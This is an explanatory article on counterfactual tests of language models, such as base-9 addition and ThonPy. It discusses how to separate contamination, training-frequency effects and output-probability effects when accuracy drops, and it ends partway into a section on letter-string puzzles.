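# Telling apart contamination, training-frequency effects and output-probability effects in counterfactual studies of language models

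## Counterfactual studies and three explanations of a drop in accuracy

A counterfactual study tests a language model on a familiar task under changed rules. Researchers might ask for sums in base 9, when almost all written arithmetic is in base 10, or for the output of Python code if list positions started at 1 instead of 0. They then compare the model's accuracy under the changed rules with its accuracy under the usual ones. Accuracy usually drops, sometimes sharply.

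At least three different things can produce the drop in accuracy. The training data may have included the usual test questions and their answers. The model may have been trained far more on the usual task. Or it may tend to produce answers that are probable as text, whatever the task. Comparing two scores does not show which of these caused the drop, so it does not establish that the model never learned to add and only recites, though that may be true.

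### Why the training text matters to a test

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the Internet. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable in future. Developers then train many models to follow instructions. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that the long first phase still affects everything the model does, including tasks that look nothing like predicting words. In their view, a model that does arithmetic is still a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

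Machine-learning systems are traditionally tested on examples kept out of their training data. This is hard to do when that data is scraped from the web, because the test questions may already be on a web page somewhere. The developers of the best-known models do not publish their training data, so outside testers cannot check whether it contains the questions.

### The framework: a task, an input and a set of rules

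*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for counterfactual studies. It treats a task as a function *f* that turns an input *x* into a correct output under a set of rules *w*, which it calls a "world model". Wu and colleagues vary *w*, whereas most evaluations hold *w* fixed and vary *x* to see whether the language model can handle new questions of a known kind.

Take 27 + 62. The task *f* is addition, the input *x* is the pair of numbers, and *w* is the base:

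- *f*(27 + 62, base 10) = 89
- *f*(27 + 62, base 9) = 100

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so when adding 27 and 62, we carry whenever a column reaches nine. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. The method is the same as in base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

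Addition in base 10 is the default task here, and addition in base 9 is a counterfactual variant. The default-counterfactual gap is accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the variant. The gap should be about zero if the model has a general procedure for adding, and large if what it has learned works only in base 10. This inference holds only if the two versions are about equally hard and the model has understood the changed rule. Wu and colleagues test that understanding with a much simpler question about the same rule.

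In Wu and colleagues' framework, a counterfactual variant only has to depart from the conditions that people normally assume, which is a weaker requirement than the name suggests. They state explicitly that base-9 addition is not new, and that they do not try to guarantee its absence from the training data.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* varies *w*, here the number base, partly to avoid the problem of leaked test questions, but leaked questions can still affect the result. A model that remembers "27 + 62 = 89" gains nothing from it in the base-9 test but still earns a point in the base-10 test, which widens the gap in accuracy between the two.

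### What the models scored

Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks and ran them on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. For nearly every task, they tried the question both alone and followed by "Let's think step by step", which gets the model to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before its answer.

The addition test used 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers in each of bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Outside base 10, it included only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. For example, 27 + 62 could appear in the base-9 test, where the answer is 100, but not in the base-11 test, where the answer is still 89 because no column reaches eleven.

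GPT-4 was generally the strongest of the four models. The table shows its scores with the step-by-step phrase, except for code generation, which was tested only without it. Where a task had several counterfactual variants, the last column gives the lowest and highest scores.

| Task | Changed rule | Default, % | Changed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | bases 8, 9, 11, 16 | 98.2 | 38.6–74.0 |
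| Working out a program's output | lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Writing a program | lists start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding subject and verb | other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Logical deduction | premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects in a room | compass directions swapped or rotated | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing an object with code | upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
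| Guitar chords | one or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Ukulele chords | one or two strings retuned | 20.4 | 2.8–16.7 |
| Recalling a note in a melody | another key | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | one rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |

Guitar and ukulele count as one task. The chess result is worse than it looks because half the openings were legal, so random guessing would score 50%.

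The weaker models' accuracy fell further in arithmetic. With the step-by-step phrase in the prompt, GPT-3.5 went from 99.0% in base 10 to 9.8% in base 9, and Claude from 98.7% to 0.9%. In a few cases, though, accuracy rose. Claude was slightly better at finding subjects and verbs in scrambled word orders (57% to 62%) than in ordinary English (51%), and PaLM-2 did better in some of the altered compass worlds than in the normal one. When a model is mediocre at the default task, its accuracy may have little room to fall.

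The prompt also changes the size of the gap. Adding the step-by-step phrase raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 23.4% to 38.6%, but lowered it in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. The base-8 gap is therefore about 18 points without the phrase and 38 with it. Reports of a model's gap should state which prompt produced it.

These results come from 2023 models and don't show what current systems can do. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), which used number puzzles in several bases, the later models GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem, while GPT-4 still made mistakes in base 16. Newer models can still fail on harder arithmetic. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available reasoning models (models trained to work through a chain of thought before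 answering) 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits. The models solved every addition problem in base 10, but on average they failed to solve 40% of the multiplication problems in base 7. The 2023 study remains relevant for its method and for the question of how to interpret the results.

### Common variants and close variants

GPT-4's accuracy varied among the counterfactual bases. Without the step-by-step phrase, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which programmers use often, but 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which hardly anyone uses. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the greater abundance of bases 8 and 16 in the training data. They write that all the models do better in the common bases, which is nearly true. The exception is Claude with the step-by-step phrase, which scored 4.0% in base 11 and 1.4% in base 8, but both scores are too low for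 the difference to mean much.

GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, even though base 16 needs six letters as digits and base 11 needs only one. This favours the explanation that base 16 is more abundant in the training data over the explanation that unfamiliar digits cause the errors. However, Wu and colleagues inferred this abundance rather than counting it.

Their musical example is weaker. Guitarists often lower the bottom string from E to D, a tuning known as drop-D, and GPT-4 did better on it than on any other altered tuning. With the step-by-step phrase, it scored 25.8% on drop-D and 24.2% on the next-best tuning, which is not similarly popular. On 120 chords, that is a difference of two chords. A better comparison is with the tuning that raises the same string from E to F. This changes the pitch less than drop-D does, but GPT-4 scored only 12.5% on it.

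The compass task shows how much the interpretation of a result depends on the choice of default. Wu and colleagues chose a default coordinate system in which north points to (0, −1), because most image-processing software counts downward from the top of the screen. Swapping north and south gives the system used in ordinary school graphs, with north pointing up. GPT-4 scored 71% on this "counterfactual" world and no more than 24% on any other. PaLM-2 scored 95% on it, against 84% on the supposed default. The most likely explanation is that the swapped version was also common in the training text. Wu and colleagues point to plotting libraries that use it.

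How close a condition is to the default is separate from how common it is. Accuracy was lowest in bases 9 and 11, the closest to base 10, so commonness mattered more than closeness in arithmetic. With retuned guitars, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from standard, except in drop-D. Without the step-by-step phrase, GPT-4 scored 18.3% and 11.7% when one string moved by one note, 7.5% when it moved by two, and 1.7% when two strings changed.

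Wu and colleagues found something similar in logic without changing any rules. They took 1,204 deduction problems, asked each model whether the premises and conclusion were true, and fitted a statistical model to predict which problems it would get right. Models did better with more true premises and when the correct verdict matched their answer about the conclusion, though neither should affect pure deduction.

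### Reasoning and reciting together

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting, the two alternatives in their title, coexist on a continuum. Most counterfactual scores were above chance, and scores on the default task and its variants tended to rise and fall together, so some ability carries over. Chords that were easy for GPT-4 on a normal guitar were easier on a retuned one, and models that were stronger under the usual rules were mostly stronger under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues also see evidence of recall in longer sums, where base-10 accuracy held up much better than accuracy in the other bases.

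The strongest evidence for a transferable skill may be the improvement from adding worked examples to the prompt. A single example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, sixteen examples raised it from 38.6% to 88.4%, which shrank the gap with base 10 from about 60 points to under 12. A model that had only memorized base-10 answers could not improve this way. However, the gains were levelling off and some of the gap remained.

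Wu and colleagues consider the objection that their result is trivial, because the model probably saw the default version of a task most often and would naturally do better on it. They grant that this resembles a long-known fact of machine learning, that systems do better on data like their training data. But they reply that an ideal learner would form the general idea of addition and apply it under new conditions, much as physicists use mathematics to work out what would happen in universes unlike ours. They concede that people might also do worse in base 9 under time pressure, but say this wouldn't necessarily happen with ample time to reason and revise.

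The reply gives a good reason to care about the gap. If GPT-4 had a usable general idea of addition, telling it the base should have been nearly enough, and in 2023 it wasn't. But the reply doesn't settle what causes the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute it to "overfitting" to the default version, a term too broad to distinguish between possible causes.

### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose a model gets 98% in base 10 and 39% in base 9, roughly GPT-4's result.

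**Contamination** is the presence of a test item (a question together with its correct answer), or a close copy of one, in the training data. It is close to certain for two-digit sums, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99 and the web contains a lot of arithmetic. A model that has stored "27 + 62 = 89" can produce the 89 without adding anything. When asked for the same sum in base 9, it has either no stored answer or the wrong one. If this happens across the test, the model scores high in base 10 and low in base 9. But a model that can add would have got 89 anyway, so contamination explains a score only if it raised that score.

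A **training-frequency effect** is higher accuracy on a task because the training data contain more examples of that task, even if none of them is a test item. McCoy and colleagues expect it because neural networks, such as language models, generally do better at a task the more examples of it they have trained on. If someone removed every test sum from the training text, millions of other base-10 sums would remain, all of them carrying at ten. A model could learn from these to add pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, which is real generalization, and still fail to carry at nine. The gap between base 10 and base 9 would then be the same size as before, even though the model recalled no test items.

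An **output-probability effect** is higher accuracy when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, with the task and its difficulty held fixed. McCoy and colleagues give a small example. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly, but when there were 29 it again answered 30, a number far more common in ordinary text. Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule, by which the best answer is the one that maximizes

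P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The second factor is how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the question. With perfect estimates, it would not matter in a task with one correct answer, because the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer. A trained model's estimates are never perfect, so several answers keep some probability, and those that are more common as text have an advantage.

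An output-probability effect produces a gap in accuracy if the correct answers to the counterfactual variant are, on the whole, less probable as text. This is plausible for base 11, where 28 + 62 is 8A instead of the base-10 answer, 90. It is less clear for base 9, where the answers look like ordinary numbers. For 27 + 62, the effect should if anything help the base-9 version, because its answer is 100, which is surely a more common number than the base-10 answer, 89. Whether this explanation fits therefore depends on which answers the test contains.

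More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a single mistake may not show which ones apply. A model that answers 89 to a base-9 problem might be recalling the item from its training data, or carrying at ten because base 10 was more common in training. It might also have given several numbers similar chances of being correct and produced one that was more probable as text.

### Two meanings of "memorization"

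The literature adds to the confusion by using "memorization" for both contamination and training-frequency effects. Wu and colleagues explain that ordinary benchmarks are suspect because models may have memorized test instances, which is contamination. In discussing bases 8 and 16, they also describe a "memorization-like effect" in which models do better under more common conditions. This is a training-frequency effect, which can occur without the model having stored any particular item.

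Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, use "memorization" in the second way throughout. They had models decode words in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and they estimated memorization from how often each shift appears in a large collection of web text. Some of their test words were nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw", which are unlikely to appear in coded form in any model's training data, so they were almost certainly not measuring recall of items. They treat the probability of the answer as a separate factor. McCoy and colleagues list "idiosyncratic memorization", sensitivity to task frequency and sensitivity to output probability as three separate factors.

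*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that the accuracy of two small models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when the questions came with contrary-to-fact rules. The paper concludes that models default to "reciting memorized knowledge", based on the drop and a reading of the models' written reasoning. A chain of thought that returns to the usual rule does show that the model failed to apply the new one, but not whether this happened because the model had memorized the question, had often practiced the usual rule in training, or was drawn to an answer that was more probable as text.

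## What each explanation predicts

Each of the three explanations makes a unique prediction only in an experiment that changes one thing at a time. The table shows what to expect if a single explanation accounts for the whole gap, the two versions of the task are equally hard, and the model has understood the changed rule. A fresh item is one that researchers wrote or generated so that it cannot be in the training data.

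| | Contamination | Training-frequency effect | Output-probability effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing published items with fresh ones in the default task | Accuracy falls | No change | No change, if the new answers are as probable as the old |
| Moving to a rarer variant with the answers held fixed | No change, if all items are fresh | Accuracy falls, even on fresh items | No change |
| Making the correct answer less probable with the task held fixed | No change, if all items are fresh | No change | Accuracy falls |
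| Typical wrong answer on the variant | The stored answer to the default item | The result of following the usual rule, often the same answer | A more probable string that resembles the correct answer |
| How the effect grows with exposure | With copies of that particular item | With examples of the task, whichever items they contain | With how common the answer is in text of any kind |

### Changing one thing at a time

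If GPT-4 scored 98% in base 10 by recalling memorized sums, its accuracy should fall on sums that are not on the web. There are too few two-digit sums for any to be new, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a random pair is almost certainly new. The published sums used for comparison also need ten digits, or the new ones will be harder. If accuracy does not fall on the new sums, contamination did not produce the score on the published ones.

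Contamination may still have lowered the score on the counterfactual variant. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and altered versions of them, and measured memorization by whether a model could continue a riddle almost word for word from its first 40%. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the higher its odds of solving it (an odds ratio of 1.43, where 1 would mean no relation) and the lower its odds of solving the altered version (0.76). This is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. But it suggests that having memorized "27 + 62 = 89" can lead a model to a wrong answer in base 9 as well as a right one in base 10. A study that uses fresh items only for the default task will miss this effect, so the variant's items should also be fresh, with no published default version.

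To test for a training-frequency effect, researchers have to keep the answers the same while making the task rarer. This is possible even in arithmetic, where 27 + 57 in base 10 and 27 + 56 in base 9 both come to 84. Researchers must leave out base-10 sums with a 9 in the answer, because no base-9 sum has the same answer.

McCoy and colleagues matched answers in this way with acronyms. They gave GPT-4 lists of seven words and asked it to join either the first letters, which is a common exercise, or the second letters, which hardly anyone does. The target words, such as RESPOND, were the same in both conditions. GPT-4 scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters. Contamination is an unlikely explanation because the researchers made the word lists themselves, and matching the answers rules out answer probability.

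Another matched comparison by McCoy and colleagues leaves more room for contamination. GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no special use. With matched answers, it scored 44% on the first function and 0% on the second. McCoy and colleagues explain that the first is common because texts for international readers often give a temperature in both units. But any such pair could be a leaked test item, so GPT-4 may have recalled some of its correct answers. Uncontaminated test items would need numbers that nobody is likely to have converted.

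A test for the output-probability effect keeps the task fixed and varies how probable the correct answer is. When GPT-4 decoded sentences with every letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet, it got 51% right if the original sentence was ordinary English and 13% right if it was a jumble of words. McCoy and colleagues checked that the encoded texts were about equally improbable in the two conditions, so the probability of the input text does not explain the difference. The ordinary sentences came from a news site, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training, though probably not in encoded form.

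Anyone who can search the training data or add to it can test the predictions about exposure. Under contamination, ten more copies of "27 + 62 = 89" help with that sum and no other. Under a training-frequency effect, a million more base-10 sums help with base-10 addition in general. An output-probability effect can arise without any arithmetic in the text, since prices and percentages also make "100" a common string.

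### Why one comparison cannot divide the gap

The usual comparison between base 10 and base 9 changes three things at once: how likely the items are to be on the web, how common the task is, and how probable the answers are.

Suppose a study runs four tests instead of two. The numbers here are invented:

- Published items of the default task: 90%
- Fresh items of the default task: 85%
- Fresh items of a rare variant, with matched answers: 60%
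- Fresh items of the same variant, with improbable answers: 45%

The first and last tests alone would show a gap of 45 points but not its causes. The two tests in between seem to split the gap cleanly into 5 points from contamination, 25 from the rarity of the task and 15 from the improbable answers.

Now add a fifth invented result. On the default task, improbable answers cost only 2 points, so accuracy on fresh items goes from 85% to 83%. The four results on fresh items are then:

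| | Probable answers | Improbable answers | Cost of improbable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default task | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| Rare variant | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Cost of rarity | 25 points | 38 points | |

The drop from 85% to 45% can be divided in two ways. If the task changes first and the answers second, rarity accounts for 25 points and improbable answers for 15. If the answers change first, improbable answers account for 2 points and rarity for 38. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 13 points, which are lost only when a rare task and an improbable answer occur together, and the data provide no basis for assigning those points to either factor. Averaging the two orders is only a convention, and it would assign 31.5 points to rarity and 8.5 to improbable answers.

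Studies can separate these explanations by crossing the factors, which means testing every combination, and reporting the accuracy in each cell along with any split. Prabhakar and colleagues crossed task frequency with answer probability in their study of coded words.

The two factors are likely to interact. McCoy and colleagues argue that the less well a model has learned a task, the more it favors text that is probable in general. GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct sentence with the common 13-place cipher, and 68.4 edits away with the rare 10-place cipher. Some of its answers with the rare cipher were famous quotations unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

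The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Percentage points can hide effects when accuracy is close to 100%, so it helps to look at the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. In the invented example, improbable answers lower the odds by 14% on the default task and by 45% on the rare variant. The interaction is still there, but the gap between the tasks is proportionally smaller than in percentage points, where the drops are 2 and 15.

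Crossing the factors also requires many items. With 200 separate items per cell, the 13-point interaction has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The 5-point contamination effect has a standard error of about 3 points and is not distinguishable from zero. With 1,000 items per cell, the standard errors fall to about 2.7 and 1.5 points.

### The cell that is usually empty

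Crossing leaked and fresh items with the other two factors gives eight cells. In most studies, the cells for leaked counterfactual items are empty because the researchers have only just invented the counterfactual items, so they can measure the benefit of a leak only on the default task.

This may understate the effect of a leak. In the invented study, the model already gets 85% of fresh default items right, so leaked answers could add at most 15 points there, compared with 40 on the rare variant with matched answers. If the variant's items leaked, its score could rise and the default-counterfactual gap could shrink without the model getting any better at the task.

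Old test sets are one way to fill the cell. Wu and colleagues released their test data in 2023, so later models may have trained on the base-9 sums. A tester could compare accuracy on those sums with accuracy on similar base-9 sums that were not in the release. If accuracy did not differ, the result would be hard to interpret, because the developer may not have used the released data. The release also contains responses from the models tested, many of them wrong, so a later model could have learned wrong answers from it.

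Creating the leak deliberately is more reliable. This means training an openly available model on half of the variant's items and testing it on both halves. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, was trained on arithmetic under nine altered rules and compared with the standard instruction-following version. Accuracy rose by as much as 60.6 points on the training problems. On fresh problems, most gains were much smaller, and accuracy fell under some rules. Contamination predicts this gap between training and fresh problems. The exception was a rule that puts a minus sign in front of every result, where accuracy rose by 46.8 points on the training problems and 55.1 on fresh ones. The model had learned this task, so its score did not depend on having seen the items.

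### Two kinds of wrong answer

Wrong answers can also help separate the explanations, but two kinds are easy to confuse. A **default-answer error** is a wrong answer on the counterfactual variant that would be right on the default task, such as 89 for 27 + 62 in base 9. A **slip toward a more probable string** is a wrong answer that resembles the correct one but is more common as text. McCoy and colleagues produced slips by changing one word in ordinary sentences to a similar but unlikely word, then asking models to decode encoded versions of the altered sentences. When the correct sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more probable original sentence more often than the correct one.

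Default-answer errors fit both contamination and a training-frequency effect, since recalling the sum and carrying at ten both give 89. A model that ignores the base-9 instruction will also output 89. An output-probability effect predicts this error only when the default answer is a more probable string than the correct one, as with 28 + 62 in base 11, where the default answer is 90 and the correct answer is 8A.

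The case for recall is stronger with famous puzzles, because each is a single item with many copies online, and no general procedure would produce the original answer to an altered version. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles and found that models often confidently gave solutions that no longer applied. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used easy problems worded like famous hard puzzles. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the same easy problem appeared in a new setting, so the familiar wording caused at least some of the errors.

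Other cases are less clear. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and found that models gave answers the altered puzzles could not support. The models may have memorized the published answers, or they may have completed a pattern familiar from widely used languages. The paper explicitly leaves this question open.

O'Brien and colleagues ran a useful control for default-answer errors. In one of their tests, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication, and the model had to work out the rule from examples. With eight examples, the largest model in this comparison, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 28.8%. It scored 96.4% when arbitrary letters replaced the symbols, so it could easily learn a new meaning but had trouble overriding an old one. However, this control does not separate contamination from training frequency. The sums came from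 GSM8K, a popular set of school math problems, and replacing "5 + 4" with "5 A 4" removes both the practiced symbol and the text that a model might have stored.

A low rate of default-answer errors doesn't rule out contamination either. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed published math problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. Models gave the old answer 2.9% of the time on MATH-500, a benchmark from 2021, and 0.4% of the time on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American math competition. Zhao and colleagues say this would fit greater exposure to older problems, but call their evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Chance may also contribute to the difference, since AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while small numbers are common answers in many other benchmarks. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), which altered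 competition problems, the original answer accounted for less than 10% of errors in all but three models. The remaining errors could still involve recall if a model had memorized the solution method and applied it to the new numbers.

An output-probability effect predicts errors toward probable strings, but ordinary mistakes can look the same. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested a small model, Llama 3 8B, on sums of four to eight numbers and found that about 80% of its errors were in a single digit. A wrong answer close to the right one is therefore weak evidence of such an effect. Stronger evidence requires that more probable wrong answers appear more often than equally close but less probable ones.

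A single error can be hard to interpret. In base 9, the correct answer to 28 + 62 is 101, and the default answer is 90. If a model answers 100, it may have slipped toward a rounder and more common number. But it would also get 100 by carrying at ten in the right-hand column and at nine in the left, a half-learned rule that points to a training-frequency effect. Written steps can sometimes show where the error occurred. In an example from Prabhakar and colleagues, a model decodes the letters S, T, A, Z correctly and then answers STAY, so the error came after the decoding. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues report a model that correctly worked out −1 but then reasoned its way to 20, the answer to the original problem.

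Researchers should therefore work out each item's default answer and probable near misses before they look at any responses. O'Brien and colleagues sort wrong answers into default-answer errors, other wrong answers and unreadable ones. If researchers add a label for slips, they should apply it only to answers that differ from the default. When an item's default and correct answers are the same, it cannot reveal a default-answer error. In *MatheMagic* these made up 19.8% of the items, and models given neither the rule nor any examples scored about 20% by doing ordinary arithmetic. Without those items, they scored at most 0.4%.

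When the model has to infer the rule from examples, it may also find a different rule that fits them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), which used letter-string puzzles, puts answers that follow such a rule in a separate category. When O'Brien and colleagues gave GPT-5 a single example and accepted any rule that fitted it, its accuracy rose by 59 points.

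## Ruling out harder tasks and misunderstood instructions

A pocket calculator adds only in base 10, so it gives 89 for 27 + 62 whatever base the question asks for. On the addition test of Wu and colleagues, it would score 100% in base 10 and 0% in base 9. Contamination, training frequency and output probability cannot explain this gap, because the calculator has no training data. A language model that misread the instruction and added in base 10 would get the same scores.

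A gap can also appear because the variant is harder. If a model gets 5% of carries wrong in every base, it will score lower on whichever test has more carries. Researchers should check for misunderstanding and unequal difficulty before looking for causes in the training data.

### Comprehension checks

Wu and colleagues use comprehension checks, which are simpler questions about the changed rule that describe it in the same words as the task. The correct answer must differ between the original and changed rules, because otherwise a model that ignored the change could pass.

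In the arithmetic check, the model is given a number and has to name the next one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18 because there is no digit 9. The check uses 100 numbers that end in the base's highest digit, where the model has to carry, and 100 that end in 0, where it must not. The numbers ending in 0 help detect a model that carries too often, but their answers are the same in every base, since 21 always follows 20. A model that ignored the base would therefore get half of the base-9 check right, so a score of 50% is no evidence that the model understands the base.

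The programming check uses ThonPy, an invented version of Python in which list positions start at 1. The expression "qrstu"[4] picks out the letter at position 4, which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. In the drawing task, the model has to add a straight line at the top of the canvas. If it has understood that the picture should be upside down, the line ends up at the bottom.

Passing the check shows that the model understood the rule, but not that it can apply the rule throughout a longer task. For example, GPT-4 passed the check on drawings of a house and a penguin but did not turn the objects themselves as instructed.

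A failed check is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the rule, or understood it and still answered the simple question wrongly. Wu and colleagues concede that the ThonPy check is a small programming problem, so its score can understate the model's understanding.

The check may also be confusing. In the word-order task, models had to put three-word sentences back into normal English order. If the changed order is object, verb, subject, "anna saw john" means that John saw Anna. GPT-3.5 and Claude often just copied the sentence. They may have missed the rule, or the sentence may have confused them because it already looked like normal English.

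The effect under study can itself cause a model to fail a check. If a model can count in base 10 but not in base 9, that may be because base 9 is rare in its training data. Wu and colleagues make this point and treat such failures as a further sign of overfitting to the default version of the task.

They also argue that a very large gap, from near-perfect to near-zero, is strong evidence of overfitting even when the model did poorly on the check. This argument is weak for arithmetic, because a model that ignored the base would show the same gap as the calculator. The wrong answers are more informative than the size of the gap. If nearly all are default answers, the model may have ignored the rule. If most are other numbers, it was probably attempting something else.

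### Extra carries, digits and tokens

Wu and colleagues tried to make the two versions of each task equally hard, but they note that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. For instance, base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

Their choice of test sums adds another difference. The base-9 test leaves out sums that have the same answer in base 10, so every sum in it involves at least one carry, whereas about 24% of base-10 sums of random two-digit numbers involve none. The base-9 answers also tend to be longer. About 81% have three digits, compared with 60% in base 10.

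This imbalance can't explain GPT-4's gap, because GPT-4 rarely failed at carrying in base 10. It scored 98.2% there, so even if all its mistakes were on sums with a carry, it got about 97.6% of those right. The imbalance could matter with a weaker model, and researchers can remove it by choosing base-10 sums with as many carries and digits as the base-9 ones. In the code-writing task, Wu and colleagues similarly compare both versions on the same programs, which are those that stop working correctly when positions start at 1.

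Tokenization is another possible source of difficulty. Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or groups of digits. If "90" is one token and "8A" is two, the base-11 answer to 28 + 62 takes an extra step to write. Wu and colleagues suspect that letter digits explain why a single worked example lowered GPT-4's accuracy in bases 11 and 16, the only two bases in the test that use letters. But letters can't be the main problem, since GPT-4 also did badly in base 9, which doesn't use them.

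A tester could measure the effect by comparing base-11 sums that contain an A with sums that don't. They could also put spaces between the digits in every base, which usually makes each digit a separate token.

### Detours through the default version

Some variants are harder only if the model uses a method that needs an extra step. Wu and colleagues asked for a particular note of a famous melody in an unusual key. Someone who remembers the melody as steps on a scale can start in any key, but someone who remembers the actual notes has to recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, and could make a mistake at either step.

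If GPT-4 transposed correctly 70% of the time, the extra step of transposing would be enough to explain its drop from 64.3% to 44.9%. Researchers could test this by giving the model the original notes and asking it only to transpose them. Prabhakar and colleagues checked the difficulty of their cipher task in a similar way, with a version that used numbers.

Wu and colleagues reply that the model was free to use either method, so choosing to transpose from the original key may itself be a sign of overfitting to that key. That seems right, but it narrows the conclusion. The model would be able to transpose, but its memory of the melody would be tied to one key.

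Converting an altered problem back to the original can also hide the accuracy gap that memorization would otherwise produce. For the logic task, Wu and colleagues give the example of replacing "dogs" with "headphones" in a problem, so that its premises contradict common sense. A model that had memorized the original could change "headphones" back to "dogs" and recall the answer. Contamination would then raise the score on both versions, and the small gap would look like evidence of reasoning. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this, and suggest that it may be why accuracy on the altered logic problems stayed fairly high.

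Other tasks are better protected against shortcuts. In the drawing task, the prompt forbids functions such as "rotate", which would let the model draw the object upright and then turn it. In ThonPy, subtracting 1 from every index doesn't always give the equivalent Python, because with dictionaries the value in brackets is a label, not a position.

A detour can widen or hide the gap, depending on how reliably the model can convert between the two versions. Researchers who suspect a detour should therefore test the conversion separately and report the score.

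### When new questions are harder than old ones

Difficulty also complicates tests for contamination within the default task. Fresh items that are harder than the published ones can lower scores in a way that looks like contamination, and easier ones can hide contamination.

Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, studied this by deliberately contaminating Llama-2 7B chat, a small, openly available model from Meta. They generated 1,000 pairs of numbers to add, 100 for each total number of digits from 5 to 14. GPT-4 wrote seven phrasings of the question, for a total of 7,000 questions.

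Before any extra training, accuracy depended heavily on the number of digits and noticeably on the phrasing. "Find the sum of" was the easiest phrasing and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values" the hardest.

The researchers then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in only one phrasing, and tested it on all 1,000 pairs in every phrasing. When the two numbers had 5, 6, 7 or 11 digits in total, the model scored higher on some phrasings of unseen pairs than on some phrasings of trained pairs, which should not happen if difficulty made no difference. A tester who compared those phrasings would have missed the contamination.

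Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Each number of digits had only 30 unseen pairs, so a score on one phrasing has a standard error of up to 9 points. The effect of phrasing before training is more reliable because it was measured on all 1,000 pairs.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues also compared two ways of repeating a leaked item. When they trained the model on each pair in four different phrasings, it averaged 61.4% on the three remaining phrasings. When they repeated a single phrasing four times, it averaged 71.0%. They conclude that less varied copies contaminate more, but they suggest this is because a fixed wording lets training focus on addition. If so, some of the extra 9.6 points would come from learning to add rather than recalling the pairs. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with unseen pairs.

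A counterfactual study should match fresh and published items on wording as well as on digits and carries, and compare them only within the same phrasing.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

A dispute about letter-string puzzles centers on what makes a variant harder. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet.

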